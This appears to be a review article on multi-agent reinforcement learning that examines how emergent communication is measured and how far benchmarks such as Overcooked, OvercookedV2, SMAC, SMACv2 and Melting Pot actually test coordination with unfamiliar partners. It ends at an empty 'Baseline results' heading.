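Jaques and colleagues saw emergent communication in Cleanup when one agent's movements let others infer where apples were. Most research on emergent communication gives agents a separate channel for messages. The messages have no fixed meaning and do not directly affect the reward, which depends only on the task. A pattern in the messages is not enough to show that the agents are communicating. Lowe, Foerster and colleagues (2019), in *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication*, found agents whose messages predicted the sender's next actions but had almost no effect on the other agents.

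### Games that require messages

In a referential game, a sender sees a target and sends a message, which a receiver uses to pick the target from several candidates. *Emergent Multi-Agent Communication in the Deep Learning Era* (Lazaridou and Baroni, 2020) describes a version with pairs of photographs from about 500 categories. The sender knows which photograph is the target and sends one symbol. The receiver sees both photographs in random order and could only guess without the symbol, so success above chance shows that the symbol carried information.

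Agents' success at a task doesn't reveal what information they exchanged. When researchers replaced the photographs with random visual noise after training, the agents still succeeded almost as often. Their symbols can't have meant "dog" or "car", and the agents probably used them to compare superficial features of the two images.

In other games, agents can also move around or choose actions that affect rewards directly. They may then succeed without communicating, and one group may outscore another just because it acts better. Researchers therefore need to measure communication separately from success.

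### Signaling and listening

Lowe and colleagues distinguish two conditions for communication. Positive signaling means that an agent's messages are statistically related to what it observes or does. Positive listening means that messages change the receiver's behavior. They found that most existing measures covered only positive signaling.

One of these is speaker consistency (SC). Let p(a, m) be the share of games in which an agent sends message m and then takes action a, and let p(a) and p(m) be the overall shares of that action and that message. Then

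SC = Σ p(a, m) · ln[p(a, m) / (p(a) · p(m))],

where the sum runs over all actions and messages. Suppose an agent uses two messages and two actions equally often. SC is 0 if they are unrelated, about 0.20 if the message matches the action 81 percent of the time, and 0.69 if it always does.

Applying the same formula to one agent's messages and the other's actions can fail to detect that the second agent is listening. Suppose the payoffs change in every game, the sender always announces its action truthfully, and the receiver always chooses the best reply. The best reply to "action 1" will be action 1 in about half the games and action 2 in the rest. Averaged over many games, the replies look unrelated to the messages, even though the receiver uses every message.

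Lowe and colleagues' own measure, the causal influence of communication (CIC), avoids this by changing the message within each game:

1. Keep the payoffs and everything else the receiver sees fixed.
2. Give the receiver each possible message m in turn, and record its probability p(a | m) of taking each action a.
3. Multiply this by p(m), the probability that the sender sends m in this game, to get p(a, m). Add up p(a, m) over all messages to get p(a).
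4. Calculate Σ p(a, m) · ln[p(a, m) / (p(a) · p(m))] and average the result over games.

Jaques and colleagues used a close relative of this quantity as a reward.

### The scrambled-message control

Lowe and colleagues trained pairs of independent learners on matrix games with two, four or eight actions per player. Before acting, each agent sent one symbol to the other from a set of four, six or ten. Both agents saw both players' payoffs.

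When the payoffs stayed the same throughout training, the agents did not learn to communicate. In the prisoner's dilemma they defected, and SC was 0. In a game where two players want to attend the same event but prefer different ones, they coordinated fully without using messages because they had settled on one event. An agent that always faces the same game can adapt to its partner's habits, so it has little need for messages.

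The researchers then drew new payoffs at random for every game, which made the partner's action harder to predict. SC rose to 0.187 in the two-action games, compared with 0.001 for random messages. Plots of the agents' policies showed one agent clearly signaling its next move. The agents appeared to have learned to announce their intentions because this helped them coordinate.

But the receivers were ignoring the announcements. The formula for CIC should give 0 when messages have no effect, but the published values have minimums equal to the natural logarithm of the number of symbols, so only the amount above the minimum measures the messages' effect.

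| Actions per player | Minimum CIC | Average CIC | Games within 2 percent of the minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.386 | 1.408 | 89.3% |
| 4 | 1.792 | 1.797 | 97.9% |
| 8 | 2.303 | 2.303 | 99.9% |

In a second, even more decisive test, the researchers trained new agents but replaced every message with a random symbol before it arrived, so nothing an agent sent could affect its partner or its own reward. They still measured SC from the original messages.

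| Training | 2 actions | 4 actions | 8 actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.202 | 0.510 | 0.541 |
| Scrambled messages | 0.198 | 0.487 | 0.597 |
| Message output left untrained | 0.171 | 0.428 | 0.686 |
| Separate networks for messages and actions | 0.028 | 0.124 | 0.020 |

Scrambling the messages left both SC and the agents' rewards essentially unchanged. In the two-action games, rewards averaged 1.42 with scrambling and 1.43 without it. The usefulness of signaling therefore can't explain why the agents learned to do it.

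### Why the messages predicted actions

The last two rows of the table point to the cause. Each agent used the same network layers to produce both its action and its message. To choose good actions, the network has to represent the games so that a linear rule can separate those that call for different actions. The message output applied another linear rule to the same representation, so even with random, untrained weights, it tends to give different messages for different intended actions.

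With separate networks, nothing caused the message network to sort games by action. Lowe and colleagues write that SC then "completely disappears". It nearly did with two and eight actions, but about a quarter of it remained with four.

The receivers had little reason to listen, because they could already see the sender's payoffs. When the researchers trained a separate network to predict an agent's action, adding that agent's message barely improved the predictions. This happened because the environment's designers had let both agents see everything they needed to choose sensibly. If each agent had seen only its own payoffs, it could have learned something new from its partner's message.

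The pattern also appeared in repeated games, where the agents used a different learning algorithm and remembered the last five rounds. In the two-action version, SC was 0.169 normally, 0.195 with scrambled messages and 0.016 with separate networks. Lowe and colleagues conjecture that the pattern could occur wherever actions and messages share layers, which is a common design. But they say their claim is "not that this specific failure case will be frequently observed". Their experiment shows that signaling can arise without listening, so evidence of signaling isn't enough to establish communication.

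### Removing messages after training

A common alternative is to blank out trained agents' messages and see whether the agents do worse. Lowe and colleagues warn that this can mislead too, since a neural network may fail when its input is unlike its training data, even if the missing part held no useful information. They recommend training agents from scratch with and without a channel and comparing the results.

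Hill, Koh and Jishnuanandh (2025) used both kinds of evidence in *Communicating Plans, Not Percepts*. Two agents on a six-by-six grid had to reach two different goals, and each could send a 0 or a 1 at every step. One agent moved up 13.54 percent of the time after receiving a 0 and 4.53 percent after a 1. The researchers took this as a sign that messages "systematically" influenced behavior. But both agents could see the whole grid, so the positions of the goals could have affected both the sender's messages and the receiver's moves.

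Setting every message to 0 lowered the success rate only from 89.4 to 88.6 percent. When agents could see just part of the grid, the same change lowered it from 31.89 to 30.26 percent. Hill and colleagues conclude that the test "confirms the messages are actively used". That conclusion is too strong, because the differences are small and there is no measure of variation between runs.

Other agents clearly depend on their messages. *Reward-Independent Messaging for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that performance dropped significantly when random messages replaced those of trained agents. Random messages provide better evidence than a blank channel would, because they are less likely to disrupt a network merely by being unfamiliar.

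### When agents fail to use a useful channel

Agents may also fail to communicate even when it would help them. *Biases for Emergent Communication in Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (Eccles, Bachrach and colleagues, 2019) attributes this to a deadlock. The receiver does best to ignore random messages, and while it ignores them, the sender gains nothing by making them informative. Messages that become slightly informative by accident may not break the deadlock, because a receiver with one clearly best action will often do better to keep ignoring them.

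As a remedy, Eccles and colleagues add two terms to the training objective, one that encourages senders to vary their messages with the situation and one that encourages receivers to react to them. Agents trained this way communicated more consistently. But a high signaling or listening score then partly reflects the training objective, so only better results on the task can show that the messages are useful. Eccles and colleagues also point out that most ways of reacting to messages are unhelpful.

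In *Emergence, Not Bandwidth*, Chauhan and Bera (2026) tested how the environment affects the value of a communication channel. In three simulated robot tasks, one agent knew the value of a hidden variable and its partner had to act on that value. The variable had four possible values, and the sender could transmit one of four symbols, just enough to distinguish them. Chauhan and Bera compared learned messages with messages from a hand-written rule and with silence, using 25 training runs for each.

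| Task | Silence | Learned messages | Hand-written messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flying observer guides a ground vehicle | 0.000 | 0.983 | 0.999 |
| Two arms move a shared bar | 0.494 | 0.562 | 0.936 |
| Two humanoids carry an object by fixed handles | 0.999 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

The humanoids didn't need messages because each could sense where its partner was pulling. The ground vehicle had no source of information other than messages, but its zero percent success rate without them overstates how much they helped, since a scripted controller without messages succeeded 24 percent of the time. Only the two-arm task distinguished learned messages from hand-written ones, and there the learned messages were statistically no better than no messages.

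Chauhan and Bera attribute this to the difficulty of finding a code. When they started training with a receiver that already understood the hand-written messages, success rose to 0.857. That receiver also had trained movement skills and 15 million extra steps of practice, so the size of the improvement is hard to interpret. They write that reinforcement learning "cannot" discover the code in this task, but their results don't fully support this, because another learning method reached 0.691 and did better than silence.

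### Vocabulary and memory

Even agents that communicate successfully may use a code unlike human language. In a compositional code, each part of a message has its own meaning, so a listener who knows "blue" and "square" can understand "blue square" without having encountered that combination before. Kottur, Moura and colleagues (2017), in *Natural Language Does Not Emerge 'Naturally' in Multi-Agent Dialog*, asked when such a code appears. They were responding to reports that learning a task was enough for agents to develop language that people could interpret.

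Their game has 64 objects, one for each combination of four colors, four shapes and four styles. An answerer sees one object, and a questioner who can't see it has to name two of its attributes, such as color and shape. Each agent sends one symbol in each of two rounds, and then the questioner guesses. The agents trained on 80 percent of the objects and got every one of those right in all three versions of the game, but their accuracy on the remaining objects differed between versions.

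| Question symbols | Answer symbols | Answerer remembers the first round | Correct on new objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 64 | Yes | 25.6% |
| 3 | 12 | Yes | 38.5% |
| 3 | 4 | No | 74.4% |

When each agent had 64 symbols, the answerer mostly ignored the questions and used a pair of symbols as a code name for the whole object, so new objects had no code name. In the next version, the questioner had one symbol for each attribute and the answerer had one for each of the 12 colors, shapes and styles. The agents still did not develop a compositional code. The questioner used its first symbol to request a pair of attributes, and the answerer named the combination of values with two symbols, the second of which meant nothing without the first.

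A compositional code appeared only when the answerer had four symbols and no memory. The answerer couldn't tell the rounds apart, so it had to answer each question independently. When asked about color, for example, it always used the same symbol for blue.

Kottur and colleagues describe this as coaxing agents toward a human-like code, and their results support that description. But the last version changed both the vocabulary and the memory, so it doesn't show whether either change would have been enough alone. The vocabulary also had exactly as many symbols as the world required, three for its attributes and four for the values of each, and a designer would have to know that structure in advance to choose those numbers.

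Later work qualifies these findings. *Information Structure in Mappings* (2025) argues that common measures overlook compositional structure when a code also contains a lot of variation. This matters less for Kottur and colleagues, who tested directly whether agents could describe new objects. *Information Structure in Mappings* also found that smaller networks develop more regular codes, which fits the finding that limits on the agents encourage structure. In *Cultural Evolution Drives the Emergence of Conventions in Neural Emergent Communication* (2026), ordinary speakers and listeners used 30 symbols when 35 were available and 64 when 500 were, but a population trained by the paper's own method settled on a compact shared code once the vocabulary was large enough. *From Signals to Structure* (2026) reports that channel capacity and memory also shape the codes of language-model agents.

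### New partners

A code that works between two agents trained together may fail with other agents. In Chauhan and Bera's ground-vehicle task, agents succeeded 98.0 percent of the time with their own partners but only 14.4 percent of the time with partners from other training runs. Translating symbols between runs closed less than a quarter of the gap, so the codes differed in more than their choice of symbols.

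In *Learning to Communicate with Strangers via Channel Randomisation Methods*, Cope and Schoots (2021) prevented this by changing the training environment. In their game, a teacher shows a student a symbol for each of three items. The teacher alone then sees one of the items and sends a symbol, and the student has to identify the item. Agents trained in self-play scored perfectly with copies of themselves but only 0.39 with strangers, close to the 0.33 expected from guessing. They had memorized a fixed code and were ignoring the demonstration.

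Shuffling the symbols at random in every episode made any fixed code useless, and success with strangers rose to 0.96. Randomly replacing some of the teacher's symbols also worked, with a best score of 0.98. Both methods depend on a game that lets strangers establish a code before they need it.

Drawings may not need such an introduction, because they can resemble what they depict. *Drawing with Strangers* (Kim, 2026) trained separate groups of agents to communicate by sketching. The receiver had to pick the right image from ten, and the sender saw a different example of the same class. For handwritten digits, the success rate between agents from different groups rose from 0.229 when each agent had trained alone to 0.898 when each group had 256 members. For small color photographs, it reached only 0.460 with groups of 64, but even members of the same group reached only 0.60 with each other.

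Kim found that agents in larger groups drew sketches closer to the images, which helps explain why strangers understood the sketches. Training many senders with a single receiver, or the reverse, helped much less. All the groups used the same network design and learned from the same kinds of images, so these strangers had much more in common than agents from different developers would.

### New tasks

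Researchers can also test a code on tasks it was not trained for. For example, *Implicit Repair with Reinforcement Learning in Emergent Communication* (2025) trains new listeners to use an existing speaker's messages for other tasks, such as reconstructing an image.

*Learning a non-linguistic code for inferred rules from reward* (Capone, 2026) studied a harder case, in which the message has to convey a rule. A speaker sees examples of a transformation, such as rotating or recoloring a grid, and sends eight symbols to an executor, which hasn't seen the examples and has to apply the rule to a new grid. Of 212 combinations of two operations held out of training, only 6 produced a transformation that training had not already covered in some form, so the main test used 100 new combinations of three operations.

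On new rules, the executor got the whole grid right in 15.8 percent of cases when the speaker learned from reward alone, and in 19.1 percent when the speaker also received the executor's error signal. A channel that could send unrestricted numbers did about as well, at 19.2 percent. New executors that learned the reward-trained code from an unchanging speaker solved 11 to 12 percent of cases, compared with 0.4 percent when Capone shuffled the messages between episodes. The code therefore carried information that new executors could use, including for new rules, though most attempts still failed. *GlossoGen* (2026) reports that newcomers vary widely in how well they learn the codes of language-model agents.

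With reward training, the result depended on the order in which the speaker met the operations. When it met single operations first, then pairs, then triples, it learned a useful code. When it met all of them from the start, it drifted toward sending the same message every time, and success fell to 2.3 percent. Adding a training term that favored informative messages brought success back up to 15.0 percent. But with a different set of 17 operations, the code never collapsed in either order, and none of the four explanations Capone tried predicted which sets were at risk of collapse.

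## How much coordination Overcooked and StarCraft require

The teachers and students in Cope and Schoots's symbol game shared a goal, but those from separate training runs could not communicate. The cooking game Overcooked and the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge, two of the most widely used tests of cooperation between learning agents, also give every member of a team the same reward. Because no agent can gain by exploiting a teammate, success shows at most that the agents coordinate, with each choosing actions that fit what the others do. Later experiments found that both tests measured coordination much less well than researchers had assumed.

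### Partners who have never practiced together

Zero-shot coordination means working with a new partner without practice together. Researchers usually test it with cross-play. They train several teams separately with the same algorithm, swap members between teams, and compare the scores with those of the original teams, known as self-play scores. Gessler, Dizdarevic and colleagues (2025) argue in *OvercookedV2* that an agent that can't work with partners from another run of its own algorithm is unlikely to work well with people.

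Agents that train together can learn a strategy that fails with strangers, as a small guessing game shows. In the version that Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026) use in *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents*, Alice sees a cat or a dog and Bob has to guess which. The pair gains 10 points for a right guess and loses 10 for a wrong one. Alice can signal with a light without losing points, or give up 5 points to remove a wall so that Bob sees the animal. (Either player can also quit for a point or less.) Two agents that train together can settle on "light on means cat" and score 10 every time, so self-play favors the light. But a stranger may well have learned the opposite code. If both codes are equally likely, guessing from the light earns (10 − 10)/2 = 0 on average, so it is better to remove the wall, which guarantees 10 − 5 = 5.

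Gessler and colleagues built a similar game in which no code is necessary. Alice presses one of several numbered buttons. Button a lights bulb 2a for a cat and bulb 2a + 1 for a dog, so Bob can identify the animal by checking whether the bulb's number is even or odd. Independent learners still failed when the researchers swapped partners. Each Bob had learned only about the bulbs its own Alice used, so it failed from lack of experience, even though the failure looked like a clash of codes. A Bob that trained with an Alice pressing buttons at random got a perfect score with every partner.

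### Unfamiliar situations in Overcooked

In Overcooked, two cooks share a small grid kitchen that both can see in full. They put onions in a pot, wait for the soup, fetch a plate and deliver the dish. Both receive the same reward for each delivery. Agents that train together usually do well together but often do badly with partners they haven't trained with, and researchers took this as evidence that the agents lacked the ability to coordinate.

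Gessler and colleagues suspected a simpler cause after playing with some publicly available agents. When a person left plates on several counters, the agents stood in corners or kept putting down an onion and picking it up again, even though they could still have made soup. To test whether unfamiliar situations caused the failures with strangers, the researchers trained ten agents as follows:

1. Pair every agent with every other for some trial episodes, without any learning.
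2. Save every tenth state from these episodes.
3. Train each agent in self-play, starting every episode from a randomly chosen saved state.
4. Repeat the process ten times, keeping the total amount of training the same as for ordinary agents.

The agents never trained with each other, so they could not develop shared habits. The table gives average scores with and without the saved states.

| Layout | Ordinary training, own partner | Ordinary training, strangers | Saved states, own partner | Saved states, strangers |
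|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | 259 | 257 | 259 | 255 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 278 | 278 | 277 | 276 |
| Coordination Ring | 214 | 96 | 269 | 198 |
| Forced Coordination | 199 | 138 | 200 | 193 |
| Counter Circuit | 163 | 59 | 184 | 140 |

Agents had already played well with strangers in two of the layouts. In the other three, scores with strangers rose sharply and no pairing failed completely. Gessler and colleagues conclude that most failures come from unfamiliar states, and that Overcooked is "not suitable as a ZSC [zero-shot coordination] benchmark".

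Their claim that the method nearly closes the gap in all layouts is too strong, since gaps of 71 points in Coordination Ring and 44 in Counter Circuit remained. These gaps are large partly because self-play scores also rose. With saved states, agents in Coordination Ring scored 198 with strangers, not far below the 214 that ordinary agents scored with their own partners.

Self-play scores also rose, so starting in the middle of an episode may make agents better at the game in general, in addition to preparing them for unfamiliar partners. A comparison with states saved from self-play alone would separate these effects. The saved states also came from games among the same agents that later served as test partners, so the experiment is better evidence about the cause of the failures than about how to prepare an agent for partners its developer has never seen.

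The diagnosis affects how to interpret progress on the original game. In *Mastering Zero-Shot Interactions in Cooperative and Competitive Simultaneous Games*, Mahlau, Schubert and Rosenhahn (2024) report a 37.6 percent improvement over the previous best result in Overcooked. Their agent estimates how rational its partner is and adapts to it. It also trains with simulated partners of many skill levels, which exposes it to more situations. We can't tell from the overall score how much each of these helped.

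### What OvercookedV2 adds

The researchers' new version gives the cooks a reason to communicate. Each sees only nearby squares, and the kitchen has several ingredients. The game draws a recipe at random and displays it on a block that sometimes only one cook can see. Starting positions can also be random. A correct dish earns 20 points, and a wrong one can cost 20. There are three kinds of new layout:

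- **Grounded coordination** extends the cat-and-dog game. The informed cook can signal for free, for example by leaving an ingredient on a counter, or pay to press a button that displays the recipe to its partner.
- **Test-time protocol** has no such button, but the cooks learn whether each delivery was correct. Strangers can use this feedback to work out a code during the episode.
- **Demo cook** has neither. The uninformed cook has to infer the recipe from what its partner puts in the pot.

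The researchers then repeated their experiment with saved states.

| Layout | Ordinary training, own partner | Ordinary training, strangers | Saved states, own partner | Saved states, strangers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grounded, simple | 154 | −55 | 156 | −17 |
| Grounded, ring | 164 | −12 | 165 | −16 |
| Test-time, simple | 145 | −81 | 161 | −55 |
| Test-time, wide | 194 | −30 | 137 | −12 |
| Demo cook, simple | 172 | 36 | 170 | 112 |
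| Demo cook, wide | 195 | 40 | 192 | 60 |

Saved states helped a lot only in the simple demo-cook layout. In the grounded and test-time layouts, the average score with strangers stayed below zero. Episode recordings support the explanation that agents used incompatible codes. Agents signaled by placing an ingredient on the middle counter, and strangers who didn't share the code stopped working or kept delivering the wrong dish.

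### StarCraft without observations

The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge (SMAC) tests agents only with the teammates they trained with. It consists of 14 battle scenarios in the strategy game StarCraft II. A separate agent controls each soldier or other unit on one side, sees only part of the battlefield and cannot send messages. The game's built-in program controls the enemy. Winning can require tactics that look like close teamwork, such as attacking one enemy at a time or luring enemies into a chase. By 2022, leading algorithms won nearly every battle in most scenarios.

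*SMACv2* (Ellis, Cook and colleagues, 2022) tested whether agents needed to observe the battle at all. If a battle always begins the same way and the same actions always have the same effects, a team can win by replaying a fixed sequence of moves. The researchers trained agents that received only their own identity and the current time step. They used two leading algorithms, MAPPO and QMIX, but tried QMIX only on maps that MAPPO had not completely solved this way.

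The maps' names list the units. For example, 3s5z gives each side three stalkers and five zealots, and 5m_vs_6m sets five marines against six.

| Maps | Result without observations |
|---|---|
| 2s3z, 3s5z, 1c3s5z, bane_vs_bane | MAPPO won as often as with observations |
| 8m_vs_9m, 27m_vs_30m | High win rates, but clearly lower than with observations |
| 2c_vs_64zg | MAPPO learned nothing, but QMIX did well |
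| MMM2 | QMIX did well |
| 5m_vs_6m, 6h_vs_8z, 3s5z_vs_3s6z, corridor | Neither algorithm learned a good policy |

Overall, agents without observations did significantly worse than agents with them. But in many scenarios they won often enough to show that a team could succeed without reacting to the enemy or to each other. The agents may still have learned sequences of moves that fitted together well.

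Besides their identity and the time, the agents received a list of legal actions. Attacking an enemy was on the list only if that enemy was within range, so the list gave the agents a little information about where enemies were. This weakens the claim that they replayed a fixed sequence, but it doesn't explain why they needed almost no other information.

Tessera, Hinckeldey and colleagues (2025) tested agents without any observations in *Remembering the Markov Property in Cooperative MARL*. In one of their games, four agents earn a shared reward for predicting each other's actions. Agents with memory that could see their neighbors' last actions scored 9.97. Agents that saw nothing still scored 8.94 with memory and 9.23 without, because they had settled on simple, predictable actions. When the researchers replaced two of the four agents with programs that followed their own rules, scores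 for every kind of agent fell to between 4 and 5.

The researchers then trained new agents with two such programs as partners from the start. The programs repeated cycles of actions from a random starting point, so agents could not rely on a prearranged routine. Agents with memory learned to predict the programs' actions, while agents without observations failed. The same networks could therefore learn to watch their partners, but did so only when the environment required it.

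### Randomness and private information in SMACv2

SMACv2 draws each team's units at random from three types and varies where they start. In some battles the two sides start in mirrored positions, and in others the enemy surrounds the team. SMACv2 also gives most units their true sight and attack ranges, whereas the original used the same ranges for all units. When Ellis and colleagues repeated their test, agents without observations couldn't learn a good policy on any map.

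This shows that agents now have to look at the battle, but not that they need information from their teammates. Ellis and colleagues therefore added a harder variant in which only the first agent to spot an enemy is certain to see it later. In the strictest setting, that enemy stays invisible to everyone else. Teams nearly solved some of these battles when every agent could see the enemies, but struggled to achieve even modest results when only the first observer could. The agents would have had to communicate through their movements to choose a common target, and the algorithms mostly failed to learn this.

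Predictable battles may also have hidden a weakness in how researchers train teams. During training, many algorithms evaluate actions using the true state of the game, which the agents won't know when they play. *Attention-Based Recurrence for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning under Stochastic Partial Observability* (Phan, Ritz and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the problem with a game in which two agents stand before two doors, one of which hides a tiger. If both open the safe door they get 20 points, and if both open the other they lose 50. Each can give up 1 point to listen for the tiger, but sometimes hears it behind the wrong door.

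If the agents have heard the tiger behind different doors, they have no idea which door is safe. Opening the same door is then worth (20 − 50)/2 = −15 points on average, while listening again loses only 2 points between them. An algorithm given the tiger's location values opening the safe door at 20, so it favors a choice the agents can't identify. Phan and colleagues suggest that such algorithms did well in SMAC partly because SMAC had so little randomness. Their revision, MessySMAC, adds errors to what agents observe and varies the starting states.

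### Overstated success and misdiagnosed failure

SMAC made agents look better at coordinating than the evidence justified, because a team could win many battles without responding to anything that happened in them. In Overcooked, developers could misread why their agents failed. If they believed the agents couldn't understand a partner's intentions, they might have built elaborate models of other minds, when a wider range of starting situations would have solved much of the problem.

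Scores with strangers are not enough to distinguish the two causes of failure. In *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking*, Kang, Lee and colleagues (2026) use a game in which four agents start in the center of a grid and have to reach four different goals, which they can divide among themselves in 24 ways. Ordinary self-play agents scored 990 with their own partners and 77 with strangers. Agents trained with the researchers' method, which uses partners that avoid certain states, scored 982 and 957. Because partners with new habits also create new situations, these agents may have learned to adapt to other ways of dividing the goals, to cope with unfamiliar states, or both.

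*Probing Dec-POMDP Reasoning in Cooperative MARL* (Tessera, Hinckeldey and colleagues, 2026) uses several checks to test more directly what information agents use. It covers 37 scenarios, including versions of both StarCraft tests and both Overcooked games. Memory improved scores in only 43 percent of them, so the Coin Game is not unusual in allowing memoryless agents to do well. The paper also measures how much one agent's private information helps predict another's actions, and it reports that its measures support the design change from Overcooked to OvercookedV2. However, these checks describe the policies that current algorithms learn, and other successful policies might use different information.

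### Results on the revised tests

SMACv2 remains hard for standard algorithms. *MAGIC* (2026) reports win rates for its own method and several others on five original SMAC maps and one SMACv2 map, a battle between randomly drawn teams of five. QMIX won 92.4 percent of battles on the original map 3s5z and 36.8 percent on the SMACv2 map. MAPPO won 94.1 and 47.5 percent, and the paper's own method won 97.8 and 66.5 percent. *Breakthrough the Suboptimal Stable Point in Value-Factorization-Based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a method that earned slightly more reward than QMIX in SMACv2 but won about as often. Earning more reward therefore doesn't always lead to more wins, and a low win rate may partly reflect the reward's design.

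Progress on OvercookedV2 has been much faster. Gessler and colleagues had written that adapting to a partner during play "requires fundamentally new methods". In *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators*, Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues (2026) instead used general-purpose language models with standard programming tools. Each model had up to two hours to write a program for both cooks, test it in self-play and revise it. The finished program then played without help from the model. The table shows the average scores when programs were paired with those from other runs of the same model. It also shows the best result with unfamiliar partners among the four methods Gessler and colleagues tested.

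| Layout | Best earlier method | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grounded, simple | 46 | 137 | 134 |
| Grounded, ring | 6 | 150 | 130 |
| Test-time, simple | 6 | 155 | 172 |
| Test-time, wide | 23 | 177 | 218 |
| Demo cook, simple | 112 | 191 | 196 |
| Demo cook, wide | 62 | 211 | 203 |

Programs from separate runs of one model may be partly compatible because the model's training shaped them all. But programs written by different models also worked together better than agents from separate runs of the best earlier method. The models might also have read about the benchmark. The two Claude models questioned could name all six layouts, GPT-6 Astra could name none, and no model could reconstruct one exactly. On two layouts designed for the study, GPT-6 Astra's programs scored 66 and 77 with unfamiliar partners, compared with 31 and 36 for ordinary self-play agents. Memorized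 solutions therefore probably do not explain most of the success.

Language models do less well when they have to choose actions directly. Hayler and colleagues had them play the cat-and-dog game and told them to do well with independently developed partners. GPT-5.2 made the safe choice of removing the wall about 75 percent of the time. When the prompt added that the partner was an identical copy, this fell to about 5 percent, and the model usually turned the light on regardless of which animal it saw, which made the signal useless. Under the original instructions, the newer GPT-5.6 Sol removed the wall far less often than GPT-5.2. Yet programs it wrote for Chirra and colleagues scored 155 and 202 with strangers in the two test-time layouts. One likely reason is that it could test and revise its programs, which Chirra and colleagues found important for consistently high scores with strangers.

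The results also depended on the instructions. Chirra and colleagues had told the models to prepare for independently written partners and to avoid private codes. When they asked only for the highest self-play score, the more capable models wrote programs that scored higher in self-play but had a larger gap between their self-play scores and their scores with independently written partners.

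## Melting Pot and its test with unfamiliar partners

Cross-play pairs agents with partners from other runs of the same training method. Melting Pot, a test suite from DeepMind, instead supplies its own partners, which its designers built to behave in particular ways. *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán et al., 2021) introduced the suite because multi-agent reinforcement learning had no widely accepted test set. Image recognition researchers test systems on pictures the systems have never seen, but existing multi-agent tests did not focus mainly on unfamiliar situations. A good score in Melting Pot shows that agents can earn reward with unfamiliar partners in an environment they already know, either by cooperating or by exploiting others' cooperation, depending on the test.

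### How a test works

The suite separates a world from its inhabitants. The substrate is the map, the objects and the rules, and the background population is a set of ready-made partners, or bots. A substrate with a background population and a set number of focal and background players makes a scenario. A test has four steps:

1. Researchers train a population of agents on the substrate by any method they like, without access to the bots.
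2. They draw the focal players at random from this population and fill the remaining places with bots.
3. Everyone plays, and the focal players do no further training.
4. The score is the average total reward of the focal players.

In a game with N players, of whom m are focal, the score is

(1/m) · Σ cᵢRᵢ,

where Rᵢ is player i's expected total reward and cᵢ is 1 for a focal player and 0 for a bot.

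The random draw in step 2 is meant to penalize a fixed division of labor. If one agent has learned only to clean and another only to harvest, the draw may produce a group with no cleaners. The 2021 suite also had a "universalization" test without bots, in which copies of a single policy filled every place. In a game about running chemical reactions, one population did well in the other tests but badly in this one, because some of its agents had specialized.

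In resident mode, focal players outnumber the bots, and the test is usually whether the group keeps cooperating when a few strangers are present. Bots outnumber the focal players in visitor mode, which can test whether newcomers adapt to local customs. Leibo and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car manufacturer that can't know whether its cars will make up a small minority of traffic or most of it.

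The demands can vary widely within one substrate, as they do in Cleanup, the river-cleaning game of Hughes and colleagues. *Melting Pot 2.0* uses a seven-player version, and four of its scenarios follow.

| Focal players | Bots | What the bots do | The designers' recommended response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4 | Clean constantly and rarely eat | Eat apples and never clean |
| 4 | 3 | Eat and never clean | Clean together, so that more apples grow than the bots can eat |
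| 3 | 4 | Alternate between 200 steps of cleaning and 200 of eating | Clean while the bots eat |
| 6 | 1 | Cleans whenever at least two others do | Have at least two players spend some time cleaning |

The first scenario, in visitor mode, penalizes agents that clean out of habit. The second, in resident mode, penalizes agents that stop cleaning because others free-ride.

### What a high score rewards

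The designers defend the first scenario by arguing that the group as a whole does best if the visitors eat, since the bots already do the cleaning and leave most of the apples. In other scenarios, the focal player gains at the bots' expense. *RPM* (Qiu, Ma and colleagues, 2022) describes the best response in each of the six scenarios it used. In three of them, based on chicken, the prisoner's dilemma and Cleanup, the best response is to take advantage of bots that always cooperate.

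Melting Pot's prisoner's dilemma scenario puts one focal player among seven cooperative bots. An agent that recognizes the cooperators and exploits them therefore scores higher than one that cooperates with them.

The score measures how well agents serve their own interests among unfamiliar players. Leibo and colleagues chose it because it is easy to interpret and works across the whole suite. The total reward of all players would not work for every game because it is always zero in the purely competitive ones. They also propose secondary measures, including the bots' average reward and how evenly it is spread among them, as a sign of how the agents might affect people.

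The researchers calculated both the main score and the bots' reward for scenarios outside resident mode, leaving out the purely competitive games. Bots usually earned more alongside agents that had trained on the group's shared reward than alongside selfish ones. The exceptions were the chemistry and cooking games, which the shared-reward agents had not learned to play well. The bots' reward is better evidence than the main score for a claim that agents treat others well.

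### How designers make the bots

Leibo and colleagues write that Melting Pot uses reinforcement learning "to reduce the human labor required to create novel test scenarios". They argue that building a new test world takes about as much work as designing a computer game. But one agent's behavior is part of another agent's environment, so adding a new bot to an existing world creates a new test.

A designer first decides what a bot should do, then writes a special reward for game events, such as eating an apple or zapping another player. These rewards can use information that the focal agents never receive. If no single reward produces the right behavior, the designer trains a bot to perform several simple behaviors and writes a short script that switches between them. One example is the Cleanup bot that cleans only when others do, which learned how to clean but reciprocates because of a rule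 a programmer wrote.

The designers train some bots alongside agents that learn from the game's ordinary rewards, because the focal players tested later may behave like those agents. They watch each candidate bot for 10 to 30 episodes and reject those that don't behave as intended. For some scenarios, they instead pick bots from a larger group. In a game where players plant berries of competing colors, for example, they picked the bots that planted the most green berries.

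The 2021 suite had 21 substrates and about 85 scenarios, or four per substrate. *Melting Pot 2.0* has more than 50 substrates and more than 250 scenarios. The claim about labor is plausible given these numbers, although neither paper measures the hours saved. The saving applies mainly to the bots' detailed movements. People still build the worlds, decide how each bot should behave and judge whether it does.

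The choice of bots also limits what the test can measure. Leibo and colleagues note that agents will do well only if their training has included behavior similar to the bots'. Unfamiliar partners in Melting Pot are therefore new individuals whose behavior should not be entirely new to the agents. The scenarios and bots are public, so the test stays held-out only if researchers choose not to train on them.

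### Baseline results

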